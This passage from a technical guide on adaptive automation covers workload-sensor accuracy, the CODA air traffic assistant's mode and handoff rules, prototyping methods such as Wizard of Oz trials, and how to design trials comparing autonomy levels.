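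Another weakness of using operator performance as a trigger is that the software can no longer measure the operator's performance on a task after taking it over, so that performance cannot be used to decide when to hand the task back.

### How well sensors read the operator

Physiological triggers are attractive because they could show when a particular person needs help. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive Systems* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload, mostly from physiological signals.

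Accuracy was lower when researchers tested a model on people whose data it had not learned from.

| | Same people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting accuracy | 44 | 13 |
| Mean accuracy | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Range | 64.9–99.7% | 66.6–98.7% |
| Studies above 90% | 38% | 8% |
| Studies below 80% | 27% | 54% |

The two columns come from different studies with different tasks and sensors, so the five-percentage-point gap does not show how much accuracy a given model would lose. The best result on new people, 98.7%, came from ten male volunteers doing a simple memory task. Another study, with 22 participants, reached 94% when its model had to distinguish two levels of memory load, but 80% when there were more levels.

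Changing the task can reduce a model's accuracy more than changing the person. Das and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a model was tested on people it had been trained on. It was 95% accurate when the level of difficulty stayed the same, 72% when the level changed, and 54% when the task changed. A development team that trains its model on a laboratory exercise and then installs it in a control room is also changing the task.

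Judging a model's accuracy also requires a standard to compare it with, and researchers have not agreed on one. In 41 of the 75 studies, the correct answer came from an objective measure such as the difficulty of the task or the person's performance. A model that has learned to recognise the hard version of a task may not detect that a person is struggling with the easy version. In 21 studies, the correct answer came from participants' own ratings, which people usually give after the task and which miss changes from minute to minute.

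If overload is rare, a system that detects it with 80% accuracy can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the system judges an operator once a minute for 100 minutes, the operator is overloaded for 10 of them, and the system is right 80% of the time in both states. It will detect 8 of the overloaded minutes and raise 18 false alarms. At 86% accuracy, it will still raise about 13 false alarms and 9 correct ones. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting helps if the errors are independent, but a heart rate raised by climbing stairs can cause several false alarms in a row.

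Only 11 of the studies estimated workload in real time, and only 7 tested a system that changed its behaviour in response to the estimate. A later section covers whether such systems help. The accuracy figures are reason enough for designers to combine sensors with other triggers and to decide what the system will do without the sensors.

### Which tasks the CODA assistant may take

The Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, shows how a team can make all four choices. It developed an assistant for en-route air traffic controllers, who manage aircraft between airports. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) published the project's rules in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*.

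The assistant may take a task only if the task meets five conditions:

1. It does not create, change or replace an instruction that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distance between aircraft.
3. Its duration and consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
5. Nothing in the current traffic, coordination or radio communication makes the transfer ambiguous.

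A routine change to the code an aircraft transmits to radar can qualify for automation, as can preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. Eligibility depends on an action's purpose as well as its type. Slowing an aircraft to smooth traffic flow may qualify, but slowing it to keep it away from another aircraft does not. The controller handles every action for flights in a suspected conflict.

The software cannot always determine why a controller is waiting. The controller may be delaying an instruction to keep options open, or waiting for a pilot to repeat one back. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the controller to reject the transfer or take the task back, but doing so requires spare attention when the assistant is supposed to be reducing the controller's workload.

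### Who authorises a transfer

CODA has three modes, which differ in what happens to an eligible task if the controller does nothing.

| Mode | What the assistant does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking the task and waits for confirmation | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking the task and allows a short time for a veto | The assistant takes the task |

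Light corresponds roughly to level 5 on the ten-level scale and Strong to level 6. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because controllers might lose track of more, while two would leave no option between doing everything by hand and letting the assistant start by itself.

The controller's authority grew during the project. At an earlier stage, described in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues assumed that controllers could not override the system. In the later design, controllers can select Manual, veto a transfer, or reclaim a task until the assistant commits to the action. After that, they must correct the result through normal procedures. This makes CODA a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation.

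### Turning demand into a score

CODA selects its mode based on three indices: traffic complexity (*T*), task and interaction load (*L*), and the controller's mental state (*M*). A high *M* means the controller has little spare capacity. Each index has a current and a predicted value, both scored 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The predicted values of *M* come from a psychological model described in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller’s Mental States* (2026).

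For each index, the software calculates a score:

*S = wc·Xc + wp·Xp*

*Xc* is the current value, *Xp* is the predicted value, and the weights *wc* and *wp* add up to 1. A larger *wp* makes the system act earlier, but also act more often on forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode.

Taking the highest score lets a high *M* increase automation by itself, although Veyrié and colleagues intend mental state to support an increase when traffic or task load also indicates demand. *M* can also reflect anything from stress to drowsiness. A controller who had grown drowsy in an almost empty sector could therefore have a high *M*, and the assistant would then take away some of the little work that remained. *M* may need to be split into two indices, one for too much demand and one for too little.

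Marsman and colleagues consulted three former controllers, who said that some stress makes a controller more efficient. One of the project's 14 early rules therefore required the system to distinguish effective from ineffective stress based on how well the controller's actions were working.

### Two thresholds and a waiting time

Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights or thresholds, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the current value has a weight of 0.6 and the predicted value a weight of 0.4. If current demand stays at 2 while the forecast switches back and forth between 2 and 3, the score moves between 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

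| Minute | Forecast | Score | One threshold at 2.2 | Up at 2.2, down at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | Manual | Manual |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Light | Light |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | Manual | Light |
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 | Light | Light |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 | Manual | Light |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | Light | Light |

The mode changes five times in six minutes with one threshold, although the traffic has hardly changed. It changes once with two thresholds, because a score of 2.0 is too low to start the assistance but too high to end it. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

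CODA has separate upward and downward thresholds, and it changes mode only after the score has stayed beyond one of them for a set period. The wait before reducing automation is at least as long as the wait before increasing it. In the example, a two-minute wait would prevent even the single switch, since the score never stays at 2.4 that long. If the peak is real, the same wait delays help to the controller by two minutes.

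Hysteresis also means that controllers cannot work out the mode from the traffic in front of them. At a score of 2.0, the system may be in either mode, depending on what happened earlier. The screen therefore has to show the mode all the time.

### Why simulate the rules first

Each of these rules looks sensible by itself, but a team can easily miss how they interact. A short program that runs them together through thousands of simulated hours will find many of the faults before a user does.

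The system in the example offers no help before a peak that it has correctly forecast from a quiet period, although helping before such peaks is much of the reason for having a forecast. When current demand is low and the forecast is high, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which is below the upward threshold of 2.2. To fix this without moving the threshold, the team would have to give the forecast a weight of at least 0.6, and the system would then act on more false forecasts.

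When current demand is high and the forecast is low, the score is exactly 2.2 and the mode should change. But many programming languages store decimal fractions inexactly and calculate 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 as 2.1999999999999997, so the mode may not change.

Replaying recorded traffic won't reveal every fault, because changing the mode can change the load that triggered it, so the simulation also has to include the effect of the assistance. Suppose the task load is 2 now with a forecast of 3, which gives a score of 2.4. The assistant takes the pending tasks, the forecast drops to 1, and the score falls to 1.6. Because that is below the threshold of 1.8, the system returns to Manual, the tasks return to the controller, and the score rises to 2.4 again. The system keeps switching because the assistance lowers the score by 0.8, while the two thresholds are only 0.4 apart. The team could prevent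 this by setting the downward threshold below 1.6 or by continuing to count the assistant's tasks as part of the load.

Useful test conditions include sudden peaks, forecasts that fluctuate rapidly and sensors that fail halfway through a shift. For each run, the team can measure the number of mode changes per hour, the shortest time spent in any mode and how long help takes to arrive after a peak. The team will have to choose its own limit on mode changes. Marsman and colleagues wanted CODA to avoid frequent changes, but said the maximum frequency still needed scientific backing.

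If a team skips this step, its operators will find the faults during the trial. The results will then mostly show how people cope with an assistant that keeps switching between levels of autonomy, and the operators may distrust the next version as well.

### When the operator-state estimate is missing

CODA attaches a confidence value to its estimate of mental state because sensors slip and models cannot estimate everyone's state reliably. If the estimate is missing or its confidence is below a minimum, the system uses only traffic and task load, and it is not allowed to enter Strong. Veyrié and colleagues say the system should then go no higher than Light or stay in Manual, depending on the safety policy.

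Their list of transitions is less clear than this description.

| Change of mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manual to Light | The score stays at or above Light's upward threshold for the waiting time |
| Light to Strong | The score stays at or above Strong's upward threshold for the waiting time, and the estimate is reliable |
| Strong to Light | The score stays at or below Strong's downward threshold for the waiting time, or the estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable |
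| Light to Manual | The score stays at or below Light's downward threshold for the waiting time, or the estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable |

When the estimate is missing and traffic is heavy, the system can move from Manual to Light, because this change does not require an estimate. If a programmer reads "becomes unavailable" as "is unavailable now", the system must then return to Manual at once. Traffic is still heavy, so after the waiting time it moves to Light again, and the cycle continues until the traffic eases or the estimate returns. A minimum stay in Light slows the cycle but does not end it. With a one-minute minimum stay and a one-minute wait in Manual, a 20-minute sensor failure would produce ten round trips.

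If the programmer takes "becomes" to mean the single moment when the estimate is lost, the rules do not cycle during one long failure. A system in Light drops to Manual once, returns to Light if demand remains high, and stays there. But CODA has only one threshold for confidence, although it has two for demand, so each dip below the minimum counts as a new loss. If confidence hovers around that minimum, the system can still switch back and forth between Light and Manual.

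Either policy in the written description would be stable if the transitions matched it. The team can cap the system at Light by deleting the clause about the missing estimate from the last row, or hold it in Manual by keeping that clause and requiring a reliable estimate in the first row.

Holding the system in Manual limits what the machine can do, but it can also add to the controller's workload. If a sensor fails during a traffic peak, the controller loses help for a reason unrelated to the traffic, and the team must decide what happens to tasks already assigned to the assistant. Capping the system at Light seems the better default for minor tasks like CODA's, since the controller still approves each transfer.

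### From 729 states to a few questions

CODA uses the current and predicted values of three indices. Each of these six values can be at one of three levels, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. A table listing them all would be too long for any controller to learn, and few safety reviewers would read it.

Veyrié and colleagues compress it into a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether predicted traffic is high. They limit each path to four questions, so the tree has at most 16 outcomes. Each outcome is an instruction to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. The path also gives the controller a short explanation, such as that automation has increased because traffic is high.

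The compression loses information, since any single path ignores at least two of the six numbers. The tree is for inspecting the design, but the thresholds control the mode during use, so an explanation from the tree is true only where the tree and the thresholds agree. A program can compare the tree's output with the score in all 729 combinations almost instantly, but checking the waiting times requires simulated sequences.

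To see whether people would accept the rules, the researchers collected 215 judgements about what the system should do in particular combinations. The respondents included project partners and students as well as expert controllers, and the researchers used the answers only as preliminary guidance for tuning.

### What controllers said

Eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, took part in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024, along with a few students. Their comments changed the design or its requirements in several places:

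- **Time to veto.** The prototype allowed 5 seconds, which the controllers in the last workshop called "much too short". They preferred 10 or 15 seconds, and wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant had started it.
- **Notice of a change.** They wanted to see five or six minutes ahead, because a change of mode affects how they plan. Three minutes was uncomfortable.
- **Mental state.** They wanted a simple warning such as "FATIGUE", with the details available only on request.
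- **Visibility.** They asked for a symbol on the radar screen beside any value that CODA had changed.
- **Checking.** They did not want to lose time verifying the assistant's work, and they recommended moderate use so that controllers would keep their skills.

The request for notice limits how the triggers can work. To announce a mode change five minutes ahead, the system has to forecast the need for it, because a sensor reading of the controller's present state arrives too late. Allowing more time for a veto, as requested, would also slow the assistant in the mode intended for the busiest periods.

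Most of these figures came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended, so a team should use them as starting values for a trial. Experiments can test how a handoff affects the person receiving it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied its effects on workload, situation awareness and trust.

### The companion trial

In March 2025, four controllers tried a CODA prototype in a human-in-the-loop simulation in Madrid. People playing pilots answered them by radio. CODA's *D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025) describes equipment including a headset that records brain activity and a device that measures how well the skin conducts electricity. Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, fell gradually in another, and had two sudden peaks in a third.

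Bonelli (2025) reported in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributed to the effort of learning the system and the need to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. However, a news post from CODA lists workload among the improvements.

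Bonelli reports that the brain recordings gave reliable real-time readings of all the mental states. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. A team that wanted to act on forecasts would therefore have better grounds for using those of workload and fatigue.

The trial had four participants, so it could easily have missed a real change in workload, and its positive findings are also uncertain. It tested a simpler scheme than the published one, because technical constraints led the team to transfer whole flights instead of individual tasks. The controller approved each transfer at the low setting, while at the high setting the system transferred flights automatically and the controller could take them back. Veyrié and colleagues list a comparison with fixed modes as future work, so the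 improvements could come from having an assistant at all, whether or not its autonomy changes.

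## Building prototypes whose autonomy can be varied

The hospital now has three schemes on paper: approval, veto, and a rule that switches between them. Clerks can try all three before the software works, because they only experience what appears on the screen and what happens if nobody responds. The developers can fake the rest, usually in one of the following ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive.

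| Prototype | What the clerk does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Reads about a busy morning and says how much the software should do | Any interaction |
| Interface mock-up | Clicks through prepared screens | Software that reacts |
| Wizard of Oz trial | Works with "software" that a hidden colleague operates | The machine's own speed and mistakes |
| Simulator with scripted automation | Handles simulated letters with programmed help | Errors that nobody planned |
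| Real software with adjustable permissions | Uses the working program on copies of old letters | Real consequences |

### Written scenarios

In a scenario study, people read about a situation and say how autonomous the machine should be. Researchers often use a factorial survey, which systematically varies a few features of the description to find out which ones change people's answers. For example, a hospital might vary the length of the queue, the urgency of the case and whether its software waits for approval.

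*Adapt and Overcome* describes a factorial survey of 103 people, which asked about the autonomy of an AI teammate in ten short scenarios where a team responds to an incident. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an agent that changed its own level of autonomy would affect a team. They concluded that designers can set the agent's level for each phase of the team's work according to how formal the procedures are and how predictable the tasks are, and that the agent should adapt in a dynamic, human-like way.

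The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) points out that hypothetical, abstract scenarios may have affected participants' answers. A clerk who reads that software "books unless you veto" may imagine a program that is nearly always right or one that is often wrong, and the researcher does not know which. Researchers can use scenarios to identify the levels people would refuse to work with and the features of a task that matter to them, but not to measure how many wrong bookings a clerk would catch.

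*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the right autonomy level for a car's functions from people's preferences. Experts first defined five levels in a workshop. In an online survey, licensed drivers then chose a level for each of 14 functions and rated each function on 12 characteristics. Each driver gave 182 answers in about 40 minutes, or less than 14 seconds per answer, so the answers are first impressions and may change once a driver has used the function.

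### Interface mock-ups

A mock-up is a set of screens, or a video, with no working system behind it. It can show whether people know which mode is on, whether they can find the veto button and how long they take to read a proposal. A workshop with a prototype was enough for CODA's controllers to say that five seconds was too short for a veto.

Mock-ups tend to make a design look better than it is. Participants give the screen their full attention, while a clerk at work may be on the telephone. A video also shows the machine working well. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) showed 34 people a video of an arm that would do part of a task by itself, and later let 24 people operate the arm while an experimenter performed the automated part. The video contained no mistakes by the experimenter, and the researchers repeated any hands-on run in which the experimenter made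 one. This kept the runs consistent, but neither study could show how people react when the arm makes a mistake.

### Wizard of Oz trials

In a Wizard of Oz trial, a person called the wizard plays the machine, usually out of sight, and participants usually believe that the machine is real. This lets a team try out a level of autonomy before anyone has programmed it.

*Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes three such trials, two of them with drivers. In the first of these two, 17 people sat in a driving simulator while a hidden driver controlled the "automated" car with a second wheel and pedals. The participants could tell the car to overtake or take the next exit, and the car would choose a safe moment. None suspected that a person was driving. They wanted this kind of influence over the car's decisions.

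In the second, ten people rode in the back of a real car, behind a curtain, and watched the road on a screen. They sent commands from a tablet to an assistant in the front, who accepted or rejected each one and signalled to the driver. Participants felt more in control when responses were quick, and they appreciated a clear reason when the car refused a command. A developer can use such findings to design a form of control between driving and being driven years before the car exists.

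The remaining trial tested how 13 pedestrians reacted to a right-hand-drive car with a dummy steering wheel on the left. A fake driver sat at the dummy wheel and read a newspaper or talked on the phone. In some runs the seat was empty, and some pedestrians could not understand that the car was in automated mode. Habibovic and colleagues recommend asking participants beforehand what they expect of automation, because this probably affects their ratings.

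A wizard can distort the results in several ways. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), researchers interviewed 20 people who had used the method, and nine mentioned delays caused by the wizard. When participants complain that the software is slow, the cause may be the wizard's typing speed. Wizards also find it hard to give the same answer every time, and Habibovic and colleagues warn that the wizard and the participant probably adapt to each other.

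The wizard may also be more capable than the finished product. If a clerk types "not Tuesdays, she has dialysis", a hidden colleague will understand, but the product may not process it correctly. This favours the more autonomous designs in a comparison, because they leave more decisions to the wizard. A strict script reduces the problem if it limits the wizard to what the product will be able to do.

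Deceiving participants also raises ethical concerns, so researchers normally tell them the truth afterwards. Some trials avoid outright deception. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief* describes a car study whose consent form stated that a licensed driver was operating the vehicle. Several participants who had not read the form closely were still convinced that the car drove itself, so the study included both people who knew about the driver and people who did not.

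### A hidden firefighter at three levels

*Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the US Naval Postgraduate School that used a wizard to compare levels of automation. The trial was intended to inform the design of future Army helicopters. Its 20 participants, most of them military officers, directed fire engines and water trucks against a simulated forest fire. They could type requests to an "automated agent", which was actually a member of the research team following a script in the next room.

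The agent became more capable in each of three ten-minute scenarios:

- **Low:** it refilled one truck per request and only acknowledged commands.
- **Medium:** it accepted two refills in one message and warned when a truck was low on water.
- **High:** it accepted three refills in one message and proposed further ones, which the participant could approve by typing "y".

The researchers based the agent's autonomy levels on levels 1, 3 and 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the match is approximate. At level 1 of that scale the computer gives no help, whereas at the corresponding level this agent refilled trucks on request.

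The median number of tasks that participants handed over rose from 14 at the low level to 20.5 at the high level. The number of messages hardly changed, so the increase came from putting several tasks into one message. The design partly caused this result, since it allowed more tasks per message at the higher levels. Going from two refills per message to three made no significant difference.

Participants' ratings of their own workload did not clearly fall. Brown and colleagues always presented the levels in rising order because they feared that people who had used a sophisticated agent would behave incoherently with a simple one. Participants therefore had the most practice when they reached the high level, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of practice and automation.

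The trial also revealed a fault in the prototype. During each scenario a second fire broke out, and the agent reported it in the chat window, which had no sound or visual alert. Only four of the first ten participants noticed the message. The others reported falling workload because they thought they had nearly finished. For the next ten, a supervisor told anyone who had missed the message to check the chat. Workload then rose throughout every scenario, with no significant difference between levels.

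If the researchers had looked only at workload among the first ten, they might have credited the automation with a reduction that came from missing a fire. A mock-up would probably not have exposed the problem, because someone examining a chat window has no fire competing for their attention.

### Simulators with scripted automation

A simulator with scripted automation replaces the wizard with a program that follows fixed rules. It takes longer to build, but it removes the effects of the wizard's fatigue and guesses about what participants meant, and it can present the same events at the same moments to everyone. This makes it better suited to measuring differences between autonomy levels. Its weakness is that the automation fails only in ways its programmers thought of.

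The US Army aviator study by Vogl and colleagues used this method to examine handoffs without first solving the problem of reading a pilot's mental state. Participants did four tasks at once on a desktop computer:

- press a button when a warning light came on;
- retune a radio on hearing their own call sign;
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick;
- keep two fuel tanks near a set level while pumps failed.

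The researchers used a workload model called IMPRINT instead of physiological sensors. The model estimates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with one another. They calculated a score for each of the 192 possible combinations of task states, and the program looked up the score for the current combination during the simulation. It could display workload over the previous 10 seconds and, because the scenario file listed upcoming events, project it 5 seconds ahead.

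When the score rose above an upper threshold, the controller chose to automate the task with the largest predicted benefit. When the score fell below a lower threshold, the controller chose a task to return to the pilot. The automation aimed to score 85% on the joystick task and 80% on the others, slightly better than a novice, so handing over every task was not always the best strategy.

Researchers can trace every handoff the model triggers to a known cause. But the model does not account for the pilot's own state, and it relies on a file listing the events of the next five seconds, which an aircraft in flight does not have. The method can show how pilots respond to handoffs when the trigger works well, but developers still have to find a trigger that works in flight.

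### Visible reasoning and forced handoffs

Twenty-four qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions in varying order. The sessions varied two features of the system. The controller's reasoning was either hidden or shown in a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds. Handoffs were either voluntary or forced. In a voluntary handoff, the system suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the system made the change, and the pilot could not prevent or reverse it.

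The table gives the effect sizes (η², roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for). The last column shows whether the effect of one choice depended on the other.

| Outcome | Visible or hidden reasoning | Voluntary or forced handoff | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Trust | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 | 0.10 (not significant) |

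The researchers concluded that visible reasoning increased workload because the panel was one more thing to watch. They had expected visible reasoning to reduce workload by removing uncertainty.

The evidence for this surprising result is weaker than the effect size suggests. Pilots' own ratings barely differed, averaging between about 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. The effect size of 0.35 comes from a test that combined ten measures, which can show that conditions differ but not which is better. Only two of the ten measures, multitasking efficiency and warning-light performance, differed significantly on their own. The report's text says that both were worse with visible reasoning, but its table of averages shows the opposite. Multitasking efficiency averaged about 0.80 with the reasoning panel and 0.63 without it, and warning-light scores averaged about 67 with it and 65 without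 it. Unless the table is wrong, pilots performed slightly better with the panel.

The panel also let pilots adjust some of the controller's decision-making, so even a clear difference could come from the extra control as well as the extra information.

The findings on handoffs and situation awareness are stronger. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions about it. Scores for understanding the situation, on a scale from 0 to 1, were higher with voluntary handoffs:

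| | Voluntary handoff | Forced handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Visible reasoning | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Memory may explain part of this difference. One question asked which tasks had been automated, which gave an obvious advantage to pilots who had operated the switches themselves. Pilots scored somewhat better on perceiving the current state of the display with forced handoffs. According to the report, hidden reasoning helped pilots anticipate events, but its table again shows the opposite, with scores of 0.21 and 0.36 when reasoning was hidden and 0.72 and 0.54 when it was visible.

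The trust result comes mainly from eye tracking. The researchers treated less time looking at an automated task as a sign of more trust. With voluntary handoffs, pilots spent 12% of their viewing time on the automated fuel task when the reasoning was hidden and 14% when it was visible, compared with 18% and 33% with forced handoffs. No other individual trust measure, including questionnaire ratings, differed significantly. Since the automation was only about 80% reliable, looking away from it may have been complacency.

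Vogl and colleagues recommend that systems ask before a handoff except in emergencies, and that systems hide their reasoning unless the pilot requests it or is in training. Their data support the first recommendation better than the second. A related experiment by Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, provides some evidence that more explanation is not always better. Participants connected the cables of a simulated computer network while an AI agent configured the devices. Participants rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and competent. But the experiment measured perceptions of the agent, so it does not settle whether visible reasoning adds to a pilot's workload.

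The Army study was also limited by its desktop task, which has none of the motion or danger of flight, and ten minutes is too short to show how trust develops. Because all four conditions were adaptive, with no manual or fixed automation for comparison, the results can't show whether adaptive automation is worth building, though they can help a team choose how to hand over a task.

### Real software with adjustable permissions

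Once the software works, a team can vary what it may do without permission. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers gave participants an agent that wrote messages for them, using a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). They compared three settings:

- **No autonomy:** the participant had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it.
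- **Risk-contingent autonomy:** the agent sent messages by itself, but waited for approval if it detected potentially sensitive information.
- **Full autonomy:** the agent sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

These names don't describe all the differences between the conditions. With "no autonomy", the agent still wrote the message and sent it after approval, which is about level 5 on the ten-level scale. With "full autonomy", participants also could not intervene, so a poor result might be due more to the missing stop button than to the automatic sending.

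The main advantage of real software is that it makes mistakes, including some that no script or wizard would produce. But this makes trials harder to compare, because one participant may meet three serious errors and another none. The middle setting also tests the detector, not just the level of autonomy. If the detector misses a sensitive message, the participant has in effect been using full autonomy without knowing it. The hospital would have the same problem if its software asked for approval only for bookings it classified as risky.

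### What a reusable testbed needs

If a team builds a separate prototype for each level of automation, other differences between the prototypes, such as fonts and response times, may affect the results. The team can avoid this by using a testbed, a single simulated environment in which it can change the autonomy and leave everything else the same.

A settings file should set the level of autonomy for each function by specifying who acts, how long a countdown lasts and what happens if the human does nothing. The hospital could then switch a function from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto by changing a few lines.

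The component that decides on handoffs should connect to the simulation through a standard interface, so that the team can replace a timer with a workload model, and later with sensors. If a wizard can use the same interface, the team can also check whether people behave the same way with the wizard as with the finished program.

The testbed should log every change of mode, the data that triggered it, what the screen showed and what the human did, all on one clock. If the eye tracker's clock is two seconds slow, a glance one second after a handoff will appear to come before it. The Army researchers used a shared timing protocol to synchronise their physiological recordings.

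Experimenters need to inject faults, such as a wrong booking, a dead sensor or a late message, at chosen moments. If software gets 2% of bookings wrong at random, about 13% of sessions with 100 bookings will contain no errors, so experimenters can't use those sessions to test whether clerks catch them. The Army testbed lets researchers set the automation's reliability, and it plays static when the automation enters a wrong radio channel.

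STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how pilots and AI share control, has some of these features. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in which the participant flies a Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles and forbidden airspace. The experimenters can change the control mode without changing the mission. They record heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and synchronise these with other mission data. The paper does not describe fault injection.

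Their pilot study compared three modes.

| Mode | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Autopilot that the pilot can switch on | 81% | 13% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| AI recommends taking over; the pilot accepts or rejects | 89% | 8% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more autonomy improves performance and reduces mental demand. They do not report the number of participants or any test of statistical significance. They list six sessions, which go through the three modes twice in the table's order. If everyone flew the sessions in that order, the average position in the sequence was 2.5 for no assistance, 3.5 for the autopilot and 4.5 for the AI, so practice alone could have produced the same ranking.

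The modes also differed in capability. The autopilot controlled altitude and heading, while the AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal. To measure the effect of autonomy alone, the experimenters would have to give both modes the same flying abilities and change only who starts the takeover.

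## Designing a trial that compares autonomy levels

The hospital can now vary the autonomy of its booking software while keeping everything else the same, so it can plan a trial. It has to finish the whole plan before the first session, because some mistakes can't be fixed once the clerks have seen the software fail.

### Step 1: Choose the conditions

A full comparison has at least five conditions: manual work, two fixed levels, a level that the operator adjusts, and a level that the system adjusts.

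| Condition | How a free appointment gets booked |
|---|---|
| Manual | The clerk finds and books it |
| Fixed, approval | The software proposes a booking and waits for the clerk |
| Fixed, veto | The software books after 60 seconds unless the clerk cancels |
| Operator-adjusted | The clerk switches between approval and veto at any time |
| System-adjusted | The software switches to the veto when the queue is long, and back when it is short |

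The manual condition belongs in the trial even though the hospital has ruled out releasing it. The National Academies warn that people working with AI can do worse than people working without it, and a trial with no manual baseline cannot detect this. The trial also needs at least two fixed levels, because a system-adjusted scheme may outperform a badly chosen fixed level but not a better one.

The trial should test the operator-adjusted condition fairly. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave students a key that automated one of their tasks for ten seconds at a time. Most had the automation on for only about 7% of the session, so the experiment largely tested manual work with an extra decision to make. The hospital should let clerks stay in a mode for as long as they like and record how much they use each one.

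### Step 2: Add a yoked control

If clerks do better when the software switches modes, its rule may have triggered the switches at the right moments, or the change of activity may have kept the clerks alert. Earlier experiments found that switching a task between human and machine on a fixed timetable could by itself improve performance.

A yoked control separates these explanations. Each clerk in the system-adjusted condition has a partner in another group. The partner's software changes mode at the same minutes, regardless of what the partner is doing. Both clerks get the same number of changes and the same time in each mode, but the changes respond only to the first clerk's situation.

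In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) used this design with 36 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while counting high-pitched tones. For the adaptive group, a computer calculated an index of mental engagement from brain activity every two seconds. The computer took over the joystick task when engagement rose above the student's own baseline and returned it when engagement fell below. The yoked group received the same switches as the adaptive group, and a third group had about as many switches at random times.

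| Group (12 students each) | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The yoked group had the same variety and did worse, so the benefit came from timing. The averages understate this benefit because they include both of each student's 16-minute sessions, and in one of them the researchers deliberately reversed the rule, so that the computer handed over the task when engagement was already high. Tracking error and workload were lowest when the adaptive group worked under the unreversed rule.

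The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, though. The difference in tracking error between the groups was barely statistically significant. When Bailey and colleagues compared a group using a similar brain-driven system with a yoked group, they found no significant difference in performance or workload.

The yoked group also differs from the adaptive group in more than timing. A clerk in the yoked group who needs little help may receive the schedule of an adaptive-group partner who needed a lot, and help at the wrong moment can do harm. If the adaptive group outperforms the yoked group, the result therefore shows that timing matters, but the adaptive scheme is worth releasing only if it also beats the fixed levels.

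Because the hospital's trigger is the queue, the team also has to schedule the busy periods differently for the two partners. If both receive the same letters at the same times, their queues will grow together, and the yoked clerk's switches will be almost as well timed as the other clerk's.

### Step 3: Decide what will fail

More automation usually looks better while it works, so a trial without failures tends to favour the most automated design. The trial has to include a failure of the automation itself. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) criticises a nuclear control-room study in which a valve failed to close while the software guiding the operators kept working. Good software may well make a stuck valve easier to handle, but that does not show how operators cope when the software is wrong. In the hospital, a doctor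 calling in sick is an ordinary event, but the software has failed if it keeps booking patients into that doctor's clinic.

Four kinds of failure test different abilities.

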